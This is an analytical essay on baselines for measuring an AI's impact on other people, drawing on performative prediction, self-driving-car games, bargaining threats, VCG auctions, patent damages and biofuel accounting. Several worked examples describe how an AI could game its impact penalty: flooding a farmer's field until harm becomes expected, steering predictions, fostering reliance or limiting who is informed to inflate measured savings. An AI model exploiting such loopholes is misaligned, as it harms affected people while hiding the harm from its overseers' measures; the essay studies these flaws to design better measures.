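Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah approached the same problem by asking what people mean when they say that someone had an impact on them. Krakovna thought the natural baseline was stepwise inaction, so that a person's impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had they done nothing. Shah objected that if every other driver suddenly did nothing, as if comatose at the wheel, there would be crashes everywhere and an enormous traffic jam. By this measure, other drivers have a huge impact on you merely by continuing to drive.

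Krakovna replied that inaction from the start fits the example better, because the comparison is then with drivers who never left their garages. Shah objected that a person has no obvious starting point, unlike a reinforcement-learning agent, which can use the beginning of its training episode. Shah also argued that the roads are always empty in that comparison, so you would constantly feel the impact of not being able to drive at 120 miles an hour.

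The comatose drivers are a case of surprise idling, because everybody on the road has planned on the assumption that the others will steer. The exchange did not address whether, in the case of empty roads, you have known about them for long. A commuter who had always been able to count on empty roads might have bought a house fifty miles from work.

Shah proposed using what the person expected the agent to do as the baseline. Other drivers then have almost no impact while they drive normally, but a driver who actually falls unconscious has a large one. Krakovna answered that this baseline is also a counterfactual, since someone still has to work out what would have happened if events had gone as expected. She added that it needs a lot of subjective information that is hard to get from people, who may not have a single expectation. Even when someone's action surprises her, she said, she often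 also thinks it was predictable. Shah largely agreed. He had offered the baseline as a prediction of what people would call impactful, had no clear way to write it in code, and took no firm view on what would work as a penalty.

  

Under an expectation baseline, harm that people have learned to expect would not count towards an AI's impact. If an AI floods a farmer's field every season, the farmer comes to expect it, so the AI's impact would be 0, even though the farmer has bought a pump because of the flooding.

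### A stable policy and the best policy

An AI that learns from data has a similar circular problem, because its policy shapes the data it learns from. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that change the outcomes they predict. For example, if a bank's model rates a borrower as risky, the bank charges more interest, which makes default more likely.

A performatively stable model is the best one for the data that arise when people use it, so retraining it on those data gives the same model back. A performatively optimal model has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data it would produce. In this section's terms, a stable policy is best with people's response B(π) held fixed, and an optimal policy is best when B(π) can change with π.

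Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the gap between stable and optimal predictions with a biased coin. A feature x is 1 or −1, and the model assigns heads a probability of ½ + θx. The true probability is ½ + μx + εθx, where εθx is the prediction's effect on the outcome. The stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε).

With μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, a modeller who starts from θ = 0 and keeps retraining gets 0.1, then 0.12, then 0.124, and approaches the stable value of 0.125, where the prediction matches the true probability. The optimal value is about 0.167, at which the model predicts heads with probability 0.667 when x is 1, although the true probability is 0.633. Overstating the bias helps because it makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. So a model that allows for people's response may gain by steering them.

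The example of the AI that releases water shows how much the two kinds of policy can differ. Suppose the AI treats the farmer's policy as fixed and still gets a reward of 1 for each release.

| | AI's net reward, surprise baseline | AI's net reward, announced baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Never releases water, farmer has no pump | 0 | 0 |
| Always releases water, farmer has a pump | 1 | −2 |

Both rows are stable under both baselines. If the farmer has no pump, releasing water earns 1 and does 5 of damage, so the AI doesn't start. If the farmer already has a pump, the farmer pays 3 whatever the AI does, so the AI gains 1 by releasing water and doesn't stop. An AI that retrains on what it observes stays in whichever row it starts in. An AI that takes the farmer's response into account picks the row with the higher number, so it floods the field under the surprise baseline and leaves it dry under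 the announced one. The announced baseline therefore prevents the damage only if the AI considers how the farmer would respond to a different policy.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor as one whose optimality "cannot be refuted on the basis of the data that it induces". Similarly, if a farmer uses a pump, records from that field will never show that the farmer could have managed without it.

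Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles at a stable point if the loss function is well behaved (smooth and strongly convex) and people's response changes only a little when the model does. Under similar conditions, all stable and optimal models lie close together. A farmer who switches from hiring to installing at p = 0.6 violates the condition on responses. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that using the same model at different times produces the same data, which excludes people who take time to learn what an AI will allow.

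Their framework always has some model in use, so it doesn't define the effect of deploying one, as *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out. The paper adds a variable D, which is 1 if people use the system and 0 if they don't. An impact measure needs the D = 0 case, which stability and optimality alone don't supply.

### Taking advantage of a cautious AI

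People can also exploit an AI's predictability. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) models a pedestrian meeting a self-driving car at a crossing as a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. According to UC Santa Cruz's *driving change*, the model first paired the pedestrian with a human driver, and the pedestrian gave way. When a self-driving car replaced the human driver, the pedestrian claimed the right to cross and won. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) explains that a human driver might be drunk or distracted, while a pedestrian knows that a self-driving car will be neither and will obey the law.

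Suppose a pedestrian loses 1 unit of utility by waiting and 10,000 by being hit. If a human driver fails to stop once in 1,000 times, the average loss from stepping out is 10 units, so the pedestrian waits. If the AI fails once in a million times, the average loss is 0.01 units, so the pedestrian steps out.

Now suppose 1,000 pedestrians cross each day, and the designer compares the AI with a human driver. If the pedestrians keep the habit they learned from the AI, the human driver hits one of them a day, a loss of 10,000. If they re-optimise, they all wait, a loss of 1,000, and the driver hits nobody. If the designer holds policies fixed, the AI looks ten times as valuable to pedestrians and gets credit for preventing collisions that would happen only because people had got used to it.

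Millard-Ball expects self-driving cars to carry their passengers slowly through dense city centres, because pedestrians can step out knowing the cars will stop. Some trips there would shift to walking and cycling. Planners could respond by fencing off the pavements and removing crossings, or by giving more streets over to pedestrians. He also expects self-driving cars to cut in front of one another, since each can rely on the other to brake.

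These are predictions from a model. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, tested something similar on people, in an online game where a participant and a program each drove a car across a one-lane bridge. Whoever started closer to the bridge had the right of way. Participants played 20 rounds and earned 13 cents a round, minus 1 cent for every two seconds they took to cross.

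For 18 participants, the program was always cautious and backed off the bridge if the human drove onto it. For another 37, it drove the same way until the participant bullied it by forcing it back when it had the right of way or blocking it until time ran out. In the next round, it punished them by driving slowly across the bridge in front of them, sounding its horn throughout. If the participant then stopped bullying it, it went back to cooperating.

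The researchers chose the punishment by solving a Stackelberg problem with a cap:

maximise V_car subject to V_human ≤ θ

where V_car and V_human are the two sides' expected payoffs when the human responds as well as possible to the car's policy. With no cap, this is the ordinary Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the car always takes the bridge first. The harshest punishment would be to block the human forever. They set θ at 2 cents, which meant holding the human up for 18 seconds.

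| | Cautious car | Punishing car |
|---|---|---|
| Bullied once, then stopped | 0 | 14 |
| Bullied more than once | 16 | 17 |

About 15% of participants never bullied the car, and the table leaves them out. All 16 participants who bullied the cautious car did so again, compared with 17 of the 31 who bullied the punishing car (p = 0.0016). Many in the cautious car's group knew they were taking advantage, since only 32% called their own driving fair, compared with 73% of the punishing car's group. One wrote that they had done whatever was in their own interests because the car was "completely submissive". The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the slow driving and the horn, and the stakes were a few cents.

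An impact penalty could rule out this defence. In the simplified game that the researchers solved, the human earns 12 cents if the car gives way and at most 2 cents if it punishes. If the car waits off the bridge in the idle branch, each punishment counts as a loss of at least 10 cents to the human. A car penalised heavily enough for such losses would never punish anyone, and drivers who learned this could bully it indefinitely. A round-by-round comparison would not count the drivers who gave way because they feared punishment.

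Recent evidence from real vehicles supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) reports interviews in which passengers found robotaxis overly cautious and said that other vehicles cut them off. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that Waymo has changed its cars' policy. A senior director of product management at Waymo told the newspaper that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive", and that cars that are too passive become disruptive. A pedestrian in the article saw a Waymo begin to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front. He guessed correctly that the company had made the cars more aggressive, so at least some people keep track of the policy behind a car's actions.

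Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a car that doesn't always yield. In their model, the car and the pedestrian approach each other in small steps, and at each step both choose to go slow or fast. Each becomes more likely to yield as they get closer, but a small chance always remains that neither will. That chance is the car's threat to the pedestrian, and it need not involve injury, since coming uncomfortably close may be enough.

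In one experiment, 27 people each crossed 20 times in front of a real vehicle. Pedestrians went first in 57% of the contested situations. That figure is weak evidence about real streets, because the experimenter started the car closer after a pedestrian won and further away after a pedestrian lost, which pushes the results towards an even split. For safety, the car moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second and participants had to walk in tiny steps. The experiment also had no always-yielding car for comparison. The pedestrians behaved as if a clash with the car were only as bad as losing 3 seconds, whereas the car's program used a value of 100 seconds. On three occasions the person in the car had to make an emergency stop. The pedestrians involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing that person, and would have been less aggressive without the safeguard.

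How readily people exploit an AI also varies between countries. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, compared about 600 people in Japan with about 600 in the United States. In one game, the first player can stop at 30 points each or trust the second, who then chooses between 70 each and taking 100 while the first gets nothing. The Americans cooperated less with an AI than with a person, and felt bad about exploiting people but not machines. The Japanese participants treated the two alike. Everyone played just once, so the difference reflects attitudes they already had, not anything they learned about the particular AI. An estimate of B(π) from one country could therefore be wrong in the other.

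*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) uses the term "machine penalty" for the tendency to cooperate less with machines, and reports that in one study a bot became less able to elicit cooperation once people knew it was a bot. The label can matter even when behaviour doesn't differ. In the experiment in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), groups of three divided 12 points, and any two players could settle the division. All 2,234 participants were human, but the screen presented some of them to the others as AI. In mixed groups, those players earned about 18% less per round, and the gap didn't clearly shrink over ten rounds.

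The same experiment gives weaker support to the idea that people exploit an AI once they have chosen it as a partner. In two-player deals, participants kept 5.37 points with a partner labelled AI and 5.26 with one labelled human, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the overall gap came from smaller shares in the deals that included AI-labelled players, and the gap appeared even when all three players agreed. For an impact measure, this means that data on how people respond to a human following π may not show how they would respond to an AI following π.

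### Threats to do damage if the AI idles

Someone who wants an AI to act can also try to make its idling look terrible. Suppose a quarry owner wants an AI to run a rock crusher. Running it earns the owner 4 and costs a neighbouring farmer 3, because dust settles on the crops. The owner threatens to block the farmer's drains if the AI idles. Blocking them would cost the farmer 10 and the owner 1.

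| Owner in the idle branch | Farmer's cost if the AI idles | Measured effect on the farmer of running the crusher |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the policy of blocking the drains | 10 | Benefit of 7 |
| Decides again once the AI has idled | 0 | Harm of 3 |
| Knew that the AI would idle before making any threat | 0 | Harm of 3 |

If the designer penalises losses to the farmer and holds the owner's policy fixed, the AI runs the crusher and pays no penalty. Requiring the owner to behave sensibly after the AI has idled removes the threat, since the owner would lose 1 and gain nothing by blocking the drains. But this works only if the owner can still back out. If the owner has built a device that blocks the drains automatically, the figure in the middle row becomes 10. The last row stays at 0, because an owner who knows that the AI will idle whatever happens has no reason to build the device.

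Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, worked out what such threats are worth by extending his earlier theory of bargaining. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) describes the resulting game. Each player chooses what to do if they fail to agree, and the players then receive the bargaining solution calculated from those choices. When they can pay each other, player i gets

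dᵢ + ½ · (S − d₁ − d₂)

where S is the total they can earn by agreeing and d₁ and d₂ are their payoffs if the threats go ahead. Each player gets their own threat payoff plus half of what agreement saves.

Running the crusher is worth 4 − 3 = 1 to the owner and farmer together. If the AI would idle without an agreement, d₁ and d₂ are both 0 and each side gets 0.5, so the owner pays the farmer 3.5 to put up with the dust. With the threat, the owner gets −1 without an agreement and the farmer gets −10. Agreeing now gains them 1 + 11 = 12 together, which they split equally, so the owner gets −1 + 6 = 5 and the farmer gets −10 + 6 = −4. The farmer now puts up with the dust and also pays the owner 1.

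Nobody blocks any drains in this outcome. The threat works because carrying it out would hurt the farmer much more than the owner. A designer who used the threatened outcome as the baseline would count the farmer as 6 better off under the agreement, although the farmer is 4 worse off than if the AI had idled and the owner had made no threat.

These figures assume that the owner would carry out the threat. Hart and Mas-Colell (2010), in *Bargaining and Cooperation in Strategic Form Games*, present a bargaining procedure inspired by Nash's model, with commitment to threats as a key feature. Houba and Bolt (1997), in *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, analysed the bargaining step by step, including a version without commitment, and got results that differed from those of the standard models. A designer still can't dismiss every costly threat as empty, because Abreu and Pearce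 (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the same two players meet repeatedly, as a quarry owner and a neighbour do.

Whether the owner makes a threat depends on what the owner expects the AI to do. An AI that measures its impact against surprise idling gives in to the threat, so an owner who knows this gains by making it. If the owner expects the AI to ignore threats, the owner gains nothing by making one, and carrying it out would leave the owner 1 worse off.

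## Which choice suits which purpose?

Judging the AI against announced idling would defeat the quarry owner's threat, but that comparison doesn't suit every purpose. An engineer measuring how a self-driving car affected the driver behind it in the last second needs a different baseline from a council deciding whether to rely on an AI's flood pumps for ten years, because the driver had no time to change policy and the council's residents have plenty.

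### What fixed policies are good for

If the designer knows everyone's policies, holding them fixed gives a single answer (or a single average, if some policies are random), whereas re-solving the game may give several, one for each equilibrium. Holding policies fixed also takes little computation, because the designer simulates the idle branch once and doesn't have to work out anyone's best response.

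Holding policies fixed also separates what one agent did from what others later chose to do. People who train teams of artificial agents have long needed something like this, since a reward shared by the whole team tells each member little about its own contribution. A common solution is the difference reward, which *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) defines as

Dᵢ = R(s, a) − R(s, a with aᵢ replaced by cᵢ)

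R is the team's reward in state s when the agents take the actions a, and cᵢ is a default action for agent i, such as doing nothing. The second term replaces agent i's action with cᵢ and keeps everyone else's the same, so over a single step this is the frozen-actions comparison. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes an early version, the Wonderful Life reward, in a problem where 168 agents each choose a night. Subtracting the second term removes some of the noise from the other 167 agents, so each agent can see more easily how its own choice affects the team's reward.

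Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, proves that the subtraction in the difference reward doesn't change which actions are best. The subtracted term doesn't depend on the agent's own action, so any change of action that raises the difference reward raises the team's reward by the same amount. Rustagi and Saisubramanian classify difference rewards as practical to compute for teams of a few hundred agents, and the Shapley value as requiring too much computation.

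The designer still has to pick the default action, which *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* notes can be problematic. One variant, the aristocrat utility, avoids this choice by using an average over the actions the agent's own policy might take. An AI that always pumps is then compared with itself pumping, so its measured contribution is 0.

The main objection to fixed policies is that they can credit an AI with preventing losses that people would have avoided themselves. Suppose an AI locks a shop every night, and the shopkeeper has stopped checking the door. A night with the door unlocked carries a 2% chance of a £500 theft, an average loss of £10. Over 250 nights, the AI appears to save £2,500 if the shopkeeper's policy stays fixed. But a shopkeeper who knew the AI wouldn't lock the door would do it themselves. If avoiding that effort is worth perhaps 50p a night, the AI really saves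 £125. If the shopkeeper had kept checking the door anyway, the AI would appear to save nothing under the fixed policy. An AI rewarded for savings measured this way would therefore gain by encouraging people to rely on it.

Garrido-Merchán similarly argues that, during training, treating other agents as part of the environment is correct only while their policies stay fixed, not when all the agents are learning at once. For example, a shopkeeper who finds the door unlocked every morning will learn from it within days, so the shopkeeper's policy can't be treated as fixed.

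### When people have time to adapt

People's old policies matter less the longer an AI idles. The table extends the earlier example, in which an AI idles without warning and the farmer hires a pump for the first flood, then installs one.

| Wet seasons without the AI | Farmer's policy fixed | What the farmer pays | Re-optimised from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 15 | 11 | 9 |
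| 10 | 50 | 32 | 30 |

For one season, fixed policies give exactly the right figure. For ten, they are out by 18 and re-optimised policies by only 2.

Re-optimisation also suits an AI whose policy people know in advance, as passengers know a bus timetable. People's houses, jobs and habits already reflect that policy, and would have been different if the AI had never run. Re-optimisation also closes the loophole where an AI floods a field until the farmer adapts.

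To let other agents re-optimise, the designer has to know what people want. Even Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, who keep policies fixed, have to assign probabilities to people's possible goals. The designer also needs a theory of how well people pursue what they want. *Theory of Minds* (2019) points out that equilibrium explains human behaviour poorly, partly because cooperative people will accept a worse outcome for themselves to help someone else.

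That objection doesn't clearly favour fixed policies. The same paper adds that without assuming some rational planning, an observer can't predict how a person's policy will adapt to a situation nobody has seen them in. A designer who has never seen the farmer's field under water must guess what the farmer would do there under the "fixed" rule, and will probably assume the farmer has some good sense.

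A more worrying problem arises when the AI is thinking of withdrawing. Suppose it has kept 100 farms dry for years and is about to stop, and the designer compares stopping with carrying on. If all the farmers re-optimise, stopping costs them 3 each. But suppose 80 can install a pump, 15 can't afford to install one but can hire, and 5 can do neither. The average cost is then

0.80 × 3 + 0.15 × 5 + 0.05 × 10 = 3.65

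and five farmers lose 10. The welfare inequality gives no protection here, because the re-optimised branch is now the one under judgement, so assuming that people cope makes the AI's conduct look better. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest scoring an outcome by whoever would be worst off, which would at least bring those five farmers into view.

### One auction, worked both ways

Economists faced the same choice when they designed auctions. In a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, participants report what each outcome is worth to them, the mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total, and each participant pays for the loss they cause to everyone else:

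payment of i = (best total the others could have without i) − (total the others get with i)

Garrido-Merchán gives an example with two items, A and B. Bidder 1 values A at 6 and doesn't want B. Bidder 2 values B at 5 and doesn't want A. Bidder 3 values the pair at 9 and either item alone at nothing. The best allocation gives A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2. There are then two ways to model bidder 1 dropping out.

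| | Bidder 1 takes part | Bidder 1 absent, allocation kept | Bidder 1 absent, allocation recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | Bidder 1 | Nobody | Bidder 3 |
| Item B | Bidder 2 | Bidder 2 | Bidder 3 |
| Total value | 11 | 5 | 9 |
| Value to bidders 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

If the rest of the allocation is held fixed, as in a difference reward, bidder 1 adds 11 − 5 = 6 to the total and does not harm the others. If the allocation is recomputed without bidder 1, bidder 1's contribution is 2. Bidder 1's presence then reduces the others' total value by 4, because bidder 3 would otherwise get both items, so the VCG payment is 4.

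The VCG payment and the difference reward both subtract what would happen without the agent, but a difference reward, as Garrido-Merchán defines it, keeps the other agents' actions fixed. The two give different results in this example, although he calls them the same formula. They give the same result for bidder 3, whose absence wouldn't change the allocation.

Letting the other agents re-optimise takes more computation than holding them fixed. *The Potential Welfare Gains from Curtailment Trading Under Non-Firm Interconnection* (2026), which studies a market for sharing out cuts in electricity supply, notes that VCG payments for N participants require N + 1 optimisations, one with everybody and one for each participant with that participant left out.

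*The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2024) proposes using VCG payments to measure and control the harm that AI agents do to others. Its version removes an agent from the current time step only, while some earlier designs remove it from that step onwards. The difference resembles the one between stepwise inaction and inaction from the start.

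This proposal may not suit a designer who wants an idle baseline, because it uses "without the AI" in an unusual sense. The mechanism chooses a joint action for everyone, and leaving the AI out of the sum removes its preferences but not its abilities. Suppose the AI loses 4 if it pumps, and the farmer loses 3 if the AI idles and nothing if it pumps. The mechanism chooses idling, since that gives the smaller total loss. But pumping is best for the farmer alone, so the AI has to pay 3 for idling. With an idle baseline, its impact would be 0. The VCG baseline is closer to the fully helpful car in the research on courteous driving.

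VCG also assumes that somebody reorganises the others for their common good, so recomputing the best allocation is a poor model of people who have no one to coordinate them. In the network with 4,000 drivers, an AI that closes the link adds about 0.31 minutes per driver if a planner would otherwise choose the routes, but saves each driver 15 minutes if they would otherwise choose for themselves.

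### The infringer's alternatives

When courts award damages, they have to imagine the world without the wrongful act. The Federal Circuit's *Grain Processing Corp. v. American Maize-Products Co.* (1999) concerned maltodextrins, food additives made from starch. Grain Processing owned a patent that American Maize had infringed for years. The two companies were the only significant suppliers of the kind in dispute, so Grain Processing claimed lost profits, arguing that American Maize's customers would otherwise have bought from it.

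American Maize replied that it would have kept its customers by using a different process. It had switched to that process in 1991, after losing in court. The switch took two weeks and raised production costs by 2.3%, and customers noticed no difference. The trial court denied lost profits and awarded a royalty of 3% of the infringing sales. Grain Processing had asked for 28% on any sales that lost profits didn't cover. The appeal court agreed, and held that the "but for" world must include what the infringer would foreseeably have done instead.

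Here the party whose conduct was on trial re-optimised, which lowered the measured harm. In the farmer's case, the person the AI affected re-optimised, which is why the harm could only rise. American Maize hadn't switched sooner because its own tests had convinced it that it wasn't infringing, so the court in effect compared the real world with one in which the company knew, before choosing a process, that the one it actually used would infringe.

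The court limited this argument by requiring the infringer to prove that an alternative not on the market was available during the period for which the patent owner claims damages. A theoretical possibility isn't enough. American Maize could show that the extra enzyme was on sale, that its effects were well known, and that the company had the equipment, skill and profit margin to use it. In 1997, the appeal court had rejected an earlier ruling because the company's switch years later didn't prove that it could have switched at the time.

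A similar burden of proof would suit re-optimised baselines for AI, though this is an inference from the patent case. Before assuming that a farmer would install a pump, the designer would need evidence that one was available and that the farmer could afford it and run it. The burden would matter even more if an AI's owner wanted to use the American Maize defence. A quarry owner might say that the AI's dust did no harm, because without the AI he would have hired a crew to crush the same rock. He should have to show that he could have found the crew and that paying them would have been worthwhile.

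Klarquist's *Lost Profits*, a law firm's digest that runs to 2025, still lists the rule. But *Patent Damages and Real Options* argues that the courts' treatment of alternatives reduces incentives to innovate. This is plausible because an infringer who can point to a cheap substitute at trial has less to lose by infringing first.

### Ethanol and the farmers who respond

In biofuel accounting, including other people's responses turned an estimated cut in emissions into an increase. Earlier studies had compared the emissions from making and burning ethanol with those from gasoline, and had credited ethanol with the carbon the crop takes out of the air. They left out how farmers elsewhere respond when corn is used for fuel instead of feed. Searchinger et al. (2008), in *Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases*, used a model of world agriculture to add that response.

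| Fuel | Emissions (grams of CO₂ equivalent per megajoule) | Compared with gasoline |
|---|---|---|
| Gasoline | 92 | – |
| Corn ethanol, land use elsewhere unchanged | 74 | −20% |
| Corn ethanol, farmers respond | 177 | +93% |

In the model, producing an extra 56 billion litres of ethanol uses the corn from 12.8 million hectares of American cropland. Corn prices rise by 40%, American corn exports fall by 62%, and farmers around the world bring 10.8 million hectares of new land into cultivation. Ploughing up forest and grassland releases carbon, at an average of 351 tonnes per hectare.

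A rough calculation comes close to the paper's figure of 167 years. The new cropland releases 10.8 million hectares × 351 tonnes per hectare, or about 3.8 billion tonnes. The ethanol saves 1.8 tonnes a year for each hectare of corn, or about 23 million tonnes a year in total. At that rate, the saving takes about 165 years to make up for the release.

In the earlier formula for a shared quantity, the direct effect saves 18 grams and the response adds 104, so b is about −5.8. The net effect is an increase of 86 grams, nearly five times the size of the direct saving.

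The size of the response depends heavily on the model. When Searchinger et al. assumed that higher prices would improve yields, cleared land would release half as much carbon and ethanol production would become cleaner, the payback time fell to 34 years. Later estimates of the land-use effect have been lower. Hertel, Golub and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of US Maize Ethanol on Global Land Use and Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, put it at 27 grams per megajoule, about a quarter of the 2008 figure. In their model, by-products and market responses such as lower demand and higher yields made up for most of the diverted corn without new cropland. Adding those 27 grams to the 74 in the table still makes ethanol's emissions about 10% higher than gasoline's. Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022), in *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard*, examined what had happened under the American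 biofuel mandate and concluded that corn ethanol's emissions were probably at least 24% higher than gasoline's.

So the designer of an impact measure can't assume that leaving out responses is a cautious simplification. But including them requires an estimate that may be wrong by a factor of four. The designer also has to decide where to end the chain of responses. Searchinger et al. calculate that Brazilian sugarcane ethanol takes 4 years to make up for the carbon released by converting land if the cane replaces only tropical pasture, and as many as 45 if the displaced ranchers then clear rainforest.

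Holding other agents' responses fixed also makes it easy for a producer to look harmless. According to the paper, a rule against growing biofuel crops on newly cleared land would have little effect, because producers would buy corn from existing fields and other farmers would clear the forest. An AI that minimised only its direct effects could similarly cause harm through other agents' responses.

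### Recent measures of harm and cooperation

Research on harm has focused more on what the AI would have done otherwise than on what other people would have done. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson) measures harm against a default action or policy that the analyst chooses. The default might be a placebo when assessing a drug, or standard clinical practice when assessing a negligent doctor.

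Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, so the survival rate is the same. Half of the patients whom treatment 2 kills would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1, compared with 0 for treatment 1. The definition compares each patient's outcome with the same patient's outcome under the default and counts only losses, so curing one patient doesn't offset killing another.

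Richens and colleagues' main definition covers one agent acting once. Replacing the action with the default leaves every other mechanism in the causal model unchanged, so the policies of any other people in the model stay fixed. The paper leaves the case of several agents to an appendix.

*Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning* (Barnett, Wantlin and Adams, 2026) uses a selfish agent as the baseline in place of the idle one. It defines cooperation by contrast with the outcome a self-interested actor would have brought about in a similar situation, given how the others behave and within a chosen horizon. Finding that outcome only requires solving a single-agent problem, which suggests that the others' policies stay fixed while the actor's own policy is re-optimised. On this definition, an AI that earns 4 by pumping shows no cooperation when it keeps a farmer's field dry, since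 a selfish AI would pump too. If the AI instead lost 1 by pumping, the same act would count as cooperative.

Both measures hold other agents' behaviour fixed, which seems reasonable for judging a particular act because others can't adapt to the act before it happens. For example, a doctor's patients can't adapt to a prescription before the doctor writes it.

### Rules in between

A designer who can't decide between the two baselines could report both numbers. The biofuel paper does this by giving its results with and without land-use change, and Hammond and colleagues suggest something similar when they report the lowest and highest values across equilibria. Neither source turns the range into a penalty for an AI. A designer could do so by penalising whichever harm is larger, though this is an inference, not a published method. The rule can be tried on the earlier examples by counting benefits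 as negative harms.

| Case | Harm, policies fixed | Harm, re-optimised | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that floods a field every season | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Rock crusher, with the owner's threat | −7 | 3 | 3 |
| Noisy bus | −5 | 2 | 2 |
| AI seller, effect on each of two rivals | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Flood pump, farmer would hire | −5 | −3 | −3 |

In the first three cases, holding policies fixed would give the AI no penalty, whereas the rule does penalise it. The rule also avoids penalising the flood pump, provided the designer penalises only losses. Its weakness is that it always uses the assumption that makes the AI look worse, even when that assumption clearly doesn't fit the time people have to respond.

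Another option is to let policies adjust after a stated delay. *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making* (Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg) uses such a rule to predict how people judge a past event. In its animations, a red figure tries to reach a star in time while a blue one moves boxes into or out of its way. To estimate whether red would have succeeded alone, the paper's model removes blue and has red keep to its actual path with a fixed probability at each step. Once red leaves that path, it follows the policy that suits a world without blue. The model's answers correlated with participants' answers at 0.97 when red planned only around the boxes, and at 0.88 when red also tried to guess blue's intentions.

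Using such a rule as a baseline for an AI is again an inference. If the farmer takes k seasons to change policy and the AI idles for n seasons, the farmer pays 5k + 3(n − k), or 3n + 2k. The designer has to estimate k, but that may be easier than choosing between the extremes. In the patent case, the court had evidence that switching took two weeks.

The delay makes manipulation worthwhile again over short periods. Suppose the AI earns 1 for each season it floods the field, and the farmer already pays 3 a season for a pump. In the idle branch, the farmer keeps paying for k seasons and then stops, so the measured harm over n seasons is 3(n − k). Flooding is worthwhile for the AI only if n is less than 1.5k. With a delay of one season, the AI still floods the field if the designer judges it over a single season, but not over two or more.

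Wu and colleagues also found that people expect one another to adapt. When participants had seen an earlier round between the same two figures, they held red more responsible for failing in the next one (72.7 out of 100, against 44.0) and blue less responsible (49.9 against 59.5). A delay rule would fit this intuition, but designers should hesitate to let it reduce an AI's penalty, because an AI that does the same damage every year would get a smaller penalty each time.

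Finally, the designer could let only informed people adjust. The algorithm in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* does this for interventions in general. Garrido-Merchán gives a reason for it when he notes that a leader isn't really a leader if the follower can't observe its policy. Applying this approach to idle baselines is an inference. If 25 of 100 farmers read a notice that the pumps will stop, those 25 pay 3 each, the rest pay 5 each, and the average is 4.5.

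Ng and colleagues give another example of how partial knowledge can backfire. A VCG mechanism decides which of two agents may fetch a treasure worth 100 to the first and 90 to the second. If neither agent takes the other into account, the first gets the treasure and pays 90. If only the first does, it subtracts the 90 it expects to pay and reports 10, so the treasure goes to the second.

Under this rule, the measured impact also depends on who is listed as informed. With 25 informed farmers, the AI's pumping appears to save 4.5 per farm, and with 100 it appears to save 3. An AI that earns credit for those savings would earn more if nobody read the notice, so the designer should decide who is on the list before the AI can influence who is told.
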